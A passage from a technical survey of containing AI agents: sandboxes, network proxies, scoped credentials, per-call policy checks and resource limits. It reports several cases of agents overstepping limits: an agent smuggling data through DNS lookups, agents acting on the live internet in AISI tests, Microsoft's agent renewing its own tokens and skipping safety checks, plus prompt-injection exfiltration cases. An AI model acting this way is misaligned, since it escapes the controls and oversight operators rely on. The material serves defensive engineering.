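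Seccomp, another Linux feature, can block this kind of call. It runs a small filter on every system call and can refuse the call based on its type and numerical arguments. It cannot reliably filter calls by file name, because the call contains only the memory address where the name is stored, and the program could change the name after the check. Wang and Zheng's sandbox therefore uses Landlock for file names and seccomp for calls that Landlock does not cover. To check a network destination, a supervisor process outside the sandbox copies it, checks the copy and makes the connection itself.

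The launcher creates a new process, applies the file rules, adds the seccomp filter and waits for the supervisor to attach. It loads the agent's command only after these steps, so the command never runs unrestricted. Every process the command starts inherits the same limits. Otherwise, an agent could escape them by writing a script and running it.

Processes started inside a sandbox inherit its restrictions, but programs already running outside do not. The `docker` command, for example, sends its request to a background service that has wide powers over the machine and starts the new container. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed process contact Docker's service effectively gives that process access to the host. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on a separate permission system, and when Claude Code controls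 the screen, it uses the real desktop.

### Sending network traffic through a proxy

To control the network, the operator removes the sandbox's direct connection and leaves one channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy has a list of allowed destinations, and the agent cannot edit that list. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a strict version in which the agent runs in a virtual machine with no network card. When the agent requests a connection, the proxy does the following:

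1. It compares the name with the list. If the name is missing, a person has up to two minutes to approve it.
2. It looks up the numerical address itself. If the agent could make its own lookups, it could hide data in the names, as an OpenAI research agent did in 2026 to reach an outside chatbot.
3. It refuses addresses on the private network, including the one from which cloud machines obtain credentials.
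4. It connects to exactly the address it checked, so the name cannot point somewhere else a moment later.

Encryption limits what a proxy can check. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program gives it. A program may be able to name an approved site and then reach a different one hosted by the same provider, which is known as domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this, but every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate.

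#### An approved address is not an approved purpose

Even a perfect check of the destination can let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how this happened with Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list of allowed destinations. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to an attacker-controlled account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with that key. The proxy approved the upload because the address was on the list.

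Anthropic's fix checks whose credential a request carries. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, and a new proxy inside the machine rejects requests to Anthropic that carry any other credential. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. However, because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent with full control of the machine might be able to disable the check.

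A credential check shows which account will receive the data, but the agent can still misuse that account. For some services, the proxy can also check the action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy for git, the tool programmers use to share code. The sandbox holds a limited credential. The proxy confirms that the agent is sending code only to the branch it is allowed to change, then adds the real credential and forwards the request.

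Most public services don't offer this distinction. Huang and colleagues found that agents used an approved source of Go packages to fetch existing solutions to problems they were supposed to solve themselves. Ghosh says that his system controls which hosts an agent can contact but not what it sends them.

#### File and network limits need each other

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Hiding the credentials file from Claude or blocking its access to the server would have stopped the leak.

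An operator needs to limit both file access and network access. If the agent can read every file, it could send any secret on the computer to any approved address that accepts uploads. If it can write anywhere, it can add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when the user opens a terminal. That line will then run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

### One package installation, step by step

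Suppose an agent on a Linux laptop runs `npm install`. Its sandbox hides everything in the home folder except the project, and the proxy allows connections only to the npm registry.

1. The harness hands the command to the launcher, which sets up the file rules and the seccomp filter before loading npm.
2. npm reads the project's list of required packages. It also looks in the home folder for a settings file, which often contains a registry password. The sandbox has hidden that file, so npm continues without it.
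3. npm has no network connection of its own and sends its request to the proxy. The registry is on the list, and the download begins.
4. npm writes the packages to `node_modules`. It also tries to keep copies in a cache in the home folder, which fails unless the operator has moved the cache or made that folder writable.
5. One package contains an installation script, and npm runs it as a child process. The script is malicious, but it inherits the sandbox. It finds no SSH keys, cannot edit `.bashrc` and cannot reach the attacker's server.
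6. The script can still contact the registry, which accepts uploads as well as downloads. With a key that the attacker included, it could publish the project's files as a new package. A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow downloads only, although the script might still hide small amounts of data in the addresses it requests.
7. The launcher starts the tests in a new sandbox without network access.

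The script could also have changed the project's own code, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can hold back all file changes until someone has inspected them. Without this feature, the developer has to review the changes or keep running the project in a sandbox.

### Three strengths of isolation

The sandbox in this example shares one kernel with every other program on the computer, as do ordinary containers, which combine namespaces with a packaged set of files. A flaw in the kernel can therefore affect every agent on the machine, even without an attacker. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent searching all files from the root directory read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Agents on one kernel also compete for memory and processor time unless the operator caps their use.

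Containers differ in which restrictions they apply. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's containers for training coding agents, which run the agents' code as root and have no seccomp filter. In an earlier version, a program elsewhere on the cluster could send commands even to sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, because incoming traffic was unrestricted. Each sandbox now requires its own token and accepts commands only from approved machines. The paper does not claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

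gVisor is stronger because it places a second kernel between the agent and the real one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. The agents still share the host's kernel, but they can reach much less of it. The disadvantage is compatibility, since gVisor imitates Linux and does not match it in every detail. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a sandbox service that began with gVisor alone moved some of its tasks to small virtual machines that behave more like ordinary Linux.

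A virtual machine gives each agent its own kernel. The agents then share only the physical hardware, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and any folders the operator shares between them. If one agent crashes its kernel, the others keep running. Major hosted platforms for running agents, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, use microVMs, which start faster than full virtual machines because they leave out most of the virtual devices.

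The table gives recent figures. Wang and Zheng measured start-up for the process sandbox and the container, and estimated it for gVisor. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports container memory, and *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's runtime overhead. The number per server comes from Huang and colleagues, and microVM start-up comes from Ghosh. The studies used different machines and tasks, so small differences between their figures mean little.

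| | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | 5 ms | No measurable slowdown of a database; 0.035 ms added to a network request and its reply when both ends are sandboxed and a supervisor checks the traffic |
| Container | About 260 ms | 50 MB idle, 200 MB at peak; at least 3,200 on one server |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection; reading files in sequence 20–40% slower |
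| MicroVM | Low hundreds of ms | At least 800 on one server |

Preparing the software often takes much longer than starting the isolation. In a test by Sivaraman and colleagues, a container whose files were not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack one layer of packages. When they restored a saved copy with a package already loaded in memory, the sandbox was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds.

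Virtual machines have two further drawbacks. Hypervisors often hand out memory in 2 MB blocks for speed, and *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that this wasted an average of 23.3 percent in coding-agent runs compared with 4 KB blocks. Many companies rent their servers as virtual machines, so each agent's machine has to run inside another one. Earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite found that this nesting more than doubled container start-up time.

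A process sandbox suits an agent that works for one person on that person's computer and runs many short commands. Containers are reasonable for running large numbers of a company's own agents if the company can tolerate an occasional crash that affects several agents at once. gVisor suits running strangers' code on servers, provided the code uses common Linux features. A virtual machine is the safest option for hostile code or for customers who must not affect each other, and an agent that needs its own Docker service or a different operating system may require one. DeepSeek runs groups of containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes a container does not directly reach the physical server.

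Even a strong sandbox does not separate the agents inside it. Ten agents in the same virtual machine can read each other's files and leave each other messages. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, because one that persists across users can carry data or malicious instructions from one user to the next.

### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products to a different degree, depending on where the agent runs and how well its user can judge what it does.

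| | claude.ai (chat) | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Virtual machine |
| Location | Anthropic's servers | User's computer | User's computer |
| Reach | Temporary files for one session | Working folder for writing, most files for reading | Folders the user selects |
| Main cost | Starting a container | User must understand commands | Starting a full virtual machine |

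When Claude runs code in the chat product, it cannot touch the user's computer. Anthropic's main concern there is protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. Claude Code has to work with the developer's own files and tools, so running it on a separate machine would remove much of its value. Claude Code users can usually read a shell command and decide whether to let it run outside the sandbox. Cowork users often cannot, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that does not depend on their judgement. Folders in Cowork can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

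Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent could not explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, but the code the agent executes still runs inside, where file and network limits apply. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs, out of the sandbox and onto the user's computer, so an administrator has to decide which of them to trust.

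The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies install to detect attacks. This software could show only that Cowork was running. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

In Anthropic's experience, the established parts (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) held, and the failures came from newer code around them. One failure was in the Cowork proxy, which approved the upload. Another was in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as the developer opened the folder. This evidence covers only Anthropic's own products, but an operator with limited time for review should probably start with the custom parts.

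### What breaks, and how people respond

A sandbox sometimes blocks legitimate work. Yan and colleagues ran 500 correct solutions to programming tasks, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. If this happens during training, the agent may be penalised for correct code. Adding the incoming and outgoing network rules also raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

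Some tools, including Docker and the file-watching program `watchman`, do not work in Claude Code's sandbox. For Docker, the documentation suggests running the command outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also retry it outside if the user approves. Administrators can turn this option off, but a team that depends on Docker will then need another way to run it, such as a virtual machine with its own Docker service.

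Many people run agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2 percent currently used a sandbox and 51.5 percent never had. Among the 33 who had used one, the most common complaints were network problems and having to set up all their tools again (8 people each), followed by difficulty sharing files (7). The survey was small and informal, and a third of respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among other users.

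People who keep the sandbox tend to widen it, because a blocked address stops their work now, while the risk of approving it is uncertain and in the future. When a Claude Code user permanently approves an address, it stays open for later tasks. Claude Code also combines the lists of writable folders set by the company, the project and the user, so a user can extend the company's list. For network addresses and readable folders, administrators can enforce only their own list. DeepSeek's platform sets network rules for each task and can change them between stages, so an address that one task needed does not have to stay open for the next.

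## Granting permissions and credentials

A network rule can let an agent reach a company's accounting service, but it doesn't control whether the agent reads one invoice or pays a thousand. A permission allows a specific action on a specific object, such as reading the March invoices, and something outside the agent checks every request against it. The agent shows that it has a permission by presenting a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that the service can verify.

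### Access that nobody meant to grant

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents with open internet access had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. It kept the agents in virtual machines but left internet access open so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions on the live internet. The open connection was enough for these actions, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine.

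Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. In a containment failure, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, agents break out of their isolation. Here the isolation held, but the testers had allowed far more than the downloads they intended. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so that limit was only an assumption and did not qualify even as a cooperative limit.

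The 19 actions are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and an error in some prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

### Least privilege

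The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is that every program and user should have only the rights that the current job requires. An agent that compares the March invoices with the payments needs to read both and write one report. If it runs under an accountant's login, it can also change a supplier's bank details or delete the ledger. The task doesn't require these extra rights, and they increase the damage a mistake can do.

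An operator can withhold files and tools that a task does not need. Limiting the authority to make decisions is harder, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*. An agent that approves other agents' work has to see that work, so hiding information from it is a weak safeguard. The operator has to restrict the decision itself, for example by requiring a second signature or making the approval reversible. Zhu has tested this design only on small samples.

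### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

An object's access list records who may do what with it. When a request arrives, the service identifies the requester and checks the list. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. Sharing a document with named readers works like an access list, while letting anyone with a secret link open it works roughly like a capability.

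Access lists make it easy to see who has access and to remove one person, whereas anyone who obtains a leaked capability can use it. But capabilities have an important advantage when a program acts for several parties, as Norm Hardy explained in 1988. He described a compiler that had permission to write statistics to a system folder. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder told the compiler to save some output under that file's name. The compiler did have the right, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it used rights it held for one purpose to carry out someone else's request.

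An agent with all its user's rights can make the same mistake:

1. Ana asks her agent to summarise a proposal from a supplier she does not know. The agent runs under her login, so it can read all her files and send email in her name.
2. The proposal contains a hidden instruction to email Ana's latest contracts to an outside address. The harness puts this text into the same prompt as Ana's request. Planting instructions in this way is known as prompt injection.
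3. The model follows the instruction and writes a call to open the contracts. The file server finds Ana on its access list and returns them.
4. The model writes a call to send the email. The mail server accepts it, because Ana may write to anyone.

The supplier had no right to see the contracts, yet every check passed. Both servers correctly established that Ana was allowed to take these actions, but they had no information about who had originated them.

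Suppose the harness had instead given the agent two capabilities, one for reading the proposal and one for writing a summary. The hidden instruction could still influence the model, and the summary might be misleading, but the agent could not open the contracts or send email. This solution fails when the task requires the dangerous permission. If Ana asks the agent to pay an attached invoice, the agent needs permission to make a payment, and the account number comes from a stranger's document, so something has to check the payment details.

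A shared agent can also be a confused deputy for its own users. In August 2026, Microsoft described this problem in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services for whole teams. A user with few permissions could ask the agent to do something that only an administrator may do. The user could also change the agent's behavior through shared memory, and the change would take effect later in an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore identifies the user's role before the model starts. The role determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can read or change, and which credentials it can use.

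### The life of a credential

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and upload the result to one branch of a repository, the shared store of a project's code. Its credential could go through the following stages:

1. *Issue.* When the task starts, an authorisation service issues a token that allows uploads to that branch for 15 minutes. The agent had no access to the repository before. Zhu proposes this as the default for all agents: no task, no access.
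2. *Storage.* As with Anthropic's git proxy, the real token stays outside the sandbox. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, which the proxy replaces on the way out. In Microsoft's system, each placeholder is good for one use, in one tool call, for one operation at one destination.
3. *Delegation.* The agent starts a sub-agent to search the project's history. The sub-agent gets a token that can read the repository but not change it.
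4. *Expiry.* After 15 minutes, the repository rejects the token. This protects against a theft that nobody has noticed. If the task takes longer, the harness has to request a new token.
5. *Revocation.* If the agent finishes after four minutes or starts to misbehave, the operator cancels the token early. The repository has to look up the token's current status for this to work. If it only verifies a signature, it will accept a cancelled token until the token expires.

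Revoking an agent's access should affect only the agent. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork's session tokens so that revoking one leaves the user's credentials intact. The operator also needs a rule for calls already running when access is revoked, since stopping a database update halfway may do more harm than letting it finish.

Short-lived credentials do little to limit an agent that can renew them itself. When a GitHub token expired in an early test of Microsoft's agent, the agent read the source code of its own harness, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use. In response, Microsoft moved the harness and credential renewal out of the agent's reach.

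The proxy cannot protect secrets that the agent finds in its data. Microsoft's agent once found a password or key in a customer's repository. It repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder that it was off limits. This left copies in two places that nobody would think to clean up when replacing the secret. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

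### Tokens that can only become narrower

Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, show how the delegation stage can work. Each holder can add restrictions to a macaroon but cannot remove any. The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key.

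Say a service holds a secret key *K* and gives an agent full access to a repository. It creates an identifier for the token and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

The agent receives the identifier and *s*₀. Before delegating, it restricts the token to reading by using *s*₀ as the key for the next code:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. It can restrict the token further in the same way, for instance to one folder:

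*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "folder /docs only")

When the service receives a request with the token, it recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. If the sub-agent deletes "read only" from the list, the codes no longer match, and the sub-agent would need *s*₀ to compute a correct one. Adding "writing allowed" has no effect, because "read only" still applies.

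The agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the service, which makes delegation fast. But it could also pass on *s*₀ unchanged, and a sub-agent in the same sandbox might find *s*₀ by itself. If the model decides whether to narrow the token, the limit on the sub-agent is cooperative. To make the limit mandatory, the harness has to narrow the token and keep the broader one away from both agents.

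Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assigns this job to software outside the model. A scope there consists of permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. At each hand-over, the software combines the parent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

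A sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent's scope and its role's scope both allow, and it inherits every prohibition from either. If the parent may read and send invoices and contracts, and the role allows reading and deleting invoices, the sub-agent may only read invoices. Muruaga proved that the resources an agent can reach never increase down the chain of sub-agents, provided each sub-agent also inherits the record of what its parent has already used up.

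### OAuth scopes and the Model Context Protocol

Most online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. An authorisation server issues a token with one or more scopes, which are labels such as `files:read`. Each service decides what its labels cover, and a label like this often covers all of a user's files. One OAuth extension lets a program exchange its token for another and can record the chain of parties acting for the user. Muruaga notes that recording the chain does not narrow the rights, and that the extension does not make the infrastructure compute a smaller scope at each step.

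The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. Its current rules took effect with the 28 July version (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). They use the same kind of scopes but are stricter about where a token works. A client must specify which tool server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. A server also may not pass the client's token to another service. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) describes the new version as turning fixes for earlier confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

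These fixes stop a server from misusing a token elsewhere, but they would not have helped Ana. Her agent used the right token at the right server each time, but it made the request for the wrong purpose.

MCP scopes also tend to grow during a session. The rules advise a client to request only the scopes it needs. If a later request needs another scope, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client should then ask for a token with the new scope plus all those it requested before, to keep access it may still need. An agent that begins with `files:read` and later saves one file may therefore keep `files:write` for the rest of the session. When a macaroon changes, by contrast, its permissions narrow. An operator who wants least privilege under MCP has to start a new session for the next task or use short-lived tokens for the extra scopes.

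Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol without checking whether a request is authorised. MCP's authorisation rules also do not apply to tool servers that run locally and communicate through standard input and output. These servers get credentials from their environment, and the operator has to protect those credentials by other means.

### Checking each tool call with ordinary code

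A scope can allow payments in general, but someone still has to decide whether a particular payment is acceptable. The harness can do this with a small program that examines every tool call before running it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, use a rule for a banking agent that amounts to this:

> Allow a payment only if the user named the payee or the payee appears in the account's transaction history.

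Suppose Ana writes "send Marek 40 euros for dinner", and she has paid Marek before. The agent calls the payment tool with Marek's account number, the program finds the number in her payment history, and the payment goes through. The agent then reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send 40 euros to an unknown account. The model writes the call, but the program blocks the payment because the account appears neither in Ana's messages nor in her payment history. The program checks only the user's messages and real tool results, so the model cannot bypass it by claiming that Ana approved the payment.

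Yu and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. For the banking tasks, they compared it with Progent, in which a language model writes a new policy for each user request.

| | Attack succeeded | User's task completed during attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
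| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The zero comes from 288 runs, in which each of 16 tasks was paired with each of nine attacks and run twice. In eight of those runs, the attack still caused the agent to make a payment, but to someone already in the transaction history. The rule allows such payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successes for the attacker. The rule also blocked some legitimate work. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, the rule refused the payment because the account number appeared only in that file, as it would in an attack. With only 16 tasks, the drop from 79.2 to 70.8 percent could be chance, but this refusal follows directly from the rule.

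The system also reduced violations of company policy when nobody was attacking. In simulated airline customer service, 234 of 353 calls that changed something (66.3 percent) broke the written policy. With the checks, 3 of 116 did. Compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the checks removed nearly all the violations without stopping much of the permitted work. The 66.3 percent figure drops to 36.8 percent if the policy is read as letting one confirmation from the customer cover several changes.

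Writing the rules is the difficult part. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the policy into rules, and one draft rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool. This blocked the two lookup tools that the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. An automatic check of the draft rules against the tools' descriptions repaired or rejected 37 percent of them for the airline and 13 percent for a retailer. Some bad rules pass this check. Yu and colleagues found one by replaying old transcripts, which showed that the rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls in successful runs. Operators can replay their own logs in the same way before switching a rule on.

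#### Combinations of permitted actions

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send external email, yet doing both in one session can leak the files. A program that checks each call separately will allow both. Muruaga's system keeps a record of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also compares each action with the task description the user supplied at the start.

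Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the test did not depend on whether the model itself resisted the attack. In AgentDojo's four domains, this stole data in 75–100 percent of cases without the checks and in none with them. Comparing actions with the task was less effective against other harms. It reduced the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destroying data and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as changing a record. The system checks the type of action but not every detail of a call, so an attack that uses the same type of action as the task can get through. The checks lowered the share of useful work completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

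### Requiring a proof for every call

Whoever writes a rule must work out in advance which tool calls are safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shifts this work to the agent. The parties write down conditions that must always hold, such as a spending limit, and a model of what each tool can do. For every call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call preserves the conditions. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after verifying the proof. Checking a proof is quick, even if finding it takes a lot of searching.

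In simplified form, a call with input *i* in state *s* requires a proof of

∀*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′)

where *D* describes every state *s*′ that the tool might produce, including intermediate ones, and *C* is the set of agreed conditions. Say a travel agent has committed 1,500 of a 2,000-euro budget. For a hotel that may charge up to 400 euros including fees, the agent can prove that the total stays at or below 1,900. For one that may charge 600, the statement is false and no proof exists. The agent can plan the trip however it likes, and the contract does not need a separate limit for each booking.

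Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination starts by then. Settlement, such as the release of a fee, happens only if the agent has proved that it reached the agreed goal.

The guarantee for every agent assumes isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the protected system only through calls that the Airlock runs. It must not be able to change the system through a file, a network connection, shared memory or a message to another process, or alter a call after the Airlock has checked it. If the travel agent also had the family's credit card number and an open internet connection, it could book a hotel directly. The Airlock's record would still show 1,500 euros, and proofs about that record would still be correct, but they would not limit what the agent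 actually spent. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox with no network route, except possibly to its model provider, and keeping all credentials outside. Direct access is acceptable only if the tool models already account for everything the agent could do with it.

The other assumptions are that the models of the tools are accurate and that the contract's conditions express what people want. The model of a payment tool is wrong if the service charges undisclosed fees, and a contract can require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. The theory covers one agent under one contract, so when agents share a resource, the tool models have to include anything other agents might do to it in the meantime. Ciliberto and colleagues do not measure whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough and without too much computation, and leave that to later work.

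### Asking a person

An approval prompt is also a permission mechanism. The harness pauses before an action, and a person grants or refuses permission for that action alone. The agent cannot continue without an answer, so the limit is mandatory, but how well it works depends on the person's attention.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. The approval rate alone does not show how carefully users reviewed the prompts. If 20 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 980, or 98 percent. A user who approves 930 refuses 70, which could include all 20 harmful actions or none. Judging the quality of the review requires knowing how many harmful actions users approved.

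When Anthropic added a sandbox, the number of permission prompts fell by 84 percent because commands inside it could run without approval. Users were interrupted far less often, but the figure does not show whether the sandbox reduced harm or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Claude Code can also let a second model approve actions. Anthropic reports that this model blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Using a model avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but it misses too many of these actions to replace a sandbox and should only supplement one.

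In its account of its Azure agent, Microsoft argues for moving authority from the model to the runtime, meaning the software and infrastructure around the model. The agent may read without approval, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but too crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. It is building a separate check, based on the operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation, that sends only the risky cases to a person. Microsoft supports this design with incidents but gives no failure rates, so its benefit is harder to judge than that of the systems with published tests.

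One of those incidents shows why whoever approves an action should see the evidence for it. The agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut down machines, and the command looked normal. A person who saw only the command would probably have approved it without learning that two checks were missing, which would have been a reason to refuse.

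Nobody saw an approval prompt, because the agent had used a path that the approval system did not cover. Microsoft later found another case in which an action blocked in one tool was still possible through a different one. Because an approval prompt on only one path leaves the others open, an operator should start from the effect, such as shutting down a machine, and find every tool, script and credential that can produce it.

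## Capping computing power, calls and money

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, but usually not how many times. An agent that may run a test suite can run it until the machine runs out of memory, and one that may call a paid service can empty the account. Preventing this requires a different running count for each resource. The count for memory falls when the agent releases it, the count for calls restarts every second, and the count for money spent only rises.

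### Control groups

The Linux kernel can add up and limit the memory and processor time used by a set of processes, called a control group or cgroup. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that a new process joins the group of the process that started it, just as it inherits a sandbox. Groups form a tree. If a team of agents has a limit of 8 GB and each agent has its own group under the team's, no setting on an agent's group can raise the team's total above 8 GB. The agents must not have write access to the files that hold these limits.

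Four controls matter most for agents:

- `memory.high` is a soft limit. Above it, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to take memory back from them. It does not kill anything, and under extreme conditions the group can exceed the limit.
- `memory.max` is a hard limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group.
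- `cgroup.freeze` halts every process in the group until someone lifts the freeze.
- `cgroup.kill` ends every process in the group, including any that are just starting.

The limits of child groups may add up to more than their parent's limit. An operator can give ten agents 2 GB of memory each under a parent limit of 8 GB, and this works well as long as they rarely peak together. If their combined use reaches 8 GB, the kernel may kill a process belonging to an agent that was within its own 2 GB limit.

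### How coding agents use memory

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a coding agent's memory and processor use in containers without resource limits. The agent ran 111 software-engineering tasks with one model and repeated 33 of them with another, for a total of 144 runs.

The agent program needed about 185 MB of memory. Test suites and package installations pushed this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. The most extreme task, a repair to a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times the average. The agents used on average only 13.2 or 7.6 percent of one processor core, depending on the model. A machine with 128 GB of memory that sets aside 2–4 GB for each agent is therefore full at 32–64 agents, with most of its processor capacity idle.

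Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why a single limit on the whole container suits such agents badly:

1. *The limit covers commands with very different needs.* A git command adds about 13.5 MB, while a test run can add more than 500 MB. If `memory.max` is set for the peak, over 90 percent of the memory goes unused. If it is near the average, the kernel kills processes during test runs.
2. *Bursts are fast.* Memory use rose by as much as 3 GB per second. A monitoring program outside the kernel takes tens of milliseconds to respond, and at that rate a delay of 50 milliseconds lets in another 150 MB.
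3. *Past use is a poor guide.* Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. Even three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

AgentCgroup, the system the paper proposes, gives every shell command its own temporary group inside the agent's group and enforces limits in the kernel. Before running a command, the agent can give an estimate of the memory it needs, and the system sets the command's `memory.high` to match. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the agent receives a message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

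In this design, the agent cooperates by stating how much memory it needs, but this is only advice, and the mandatory cap on its whole group holds even if the advice is wrong. An agent that always asks for a lot can use more memory for each command but no more in total.

A small test of AgentCgroup replayed three recorded memory traces at once, at 50 times their original speed. Together they needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority processes. With it, the kernel delayed those processes' memory requests 239 times and all three processes finished, though the high-priority one took 2.8 percent longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5 percent of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds with AgentCgroup, compared with 71 without it. The tests cover only the kernel's part of the design,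 because replaying traces doesn't show how agents would state their needs or react to messages. The prototype also relied on kernel changes that Linux had not yet accepted.

#### Correcting what agents say they need

*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheduler that makes agents declare the memory, processor time and disk traffic each command needs, then holds the command until enough resources are free. The scheduler multiplies each declaration by the average ratio of actual peak to declared need over the last 256 commands. If commands have typically used twice what the agents declared, a request for 200 MB counts as 400 MB. When memory still runs out, the scheduler stops the command that has exceeded its declaration by the most relative to its running time, so an agent gains little by understating its needs.

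The test machine had only 4 GB of memory and ran 75 recorded tasks. When all of them started at once, 11 failed. Reserving each task's peak memory in advance let all 75 finish, but the run took 6,837 seconds. With the scheduler, all 75 finished in 3,254 seconds.

#### Delaying a command instead of slowing it

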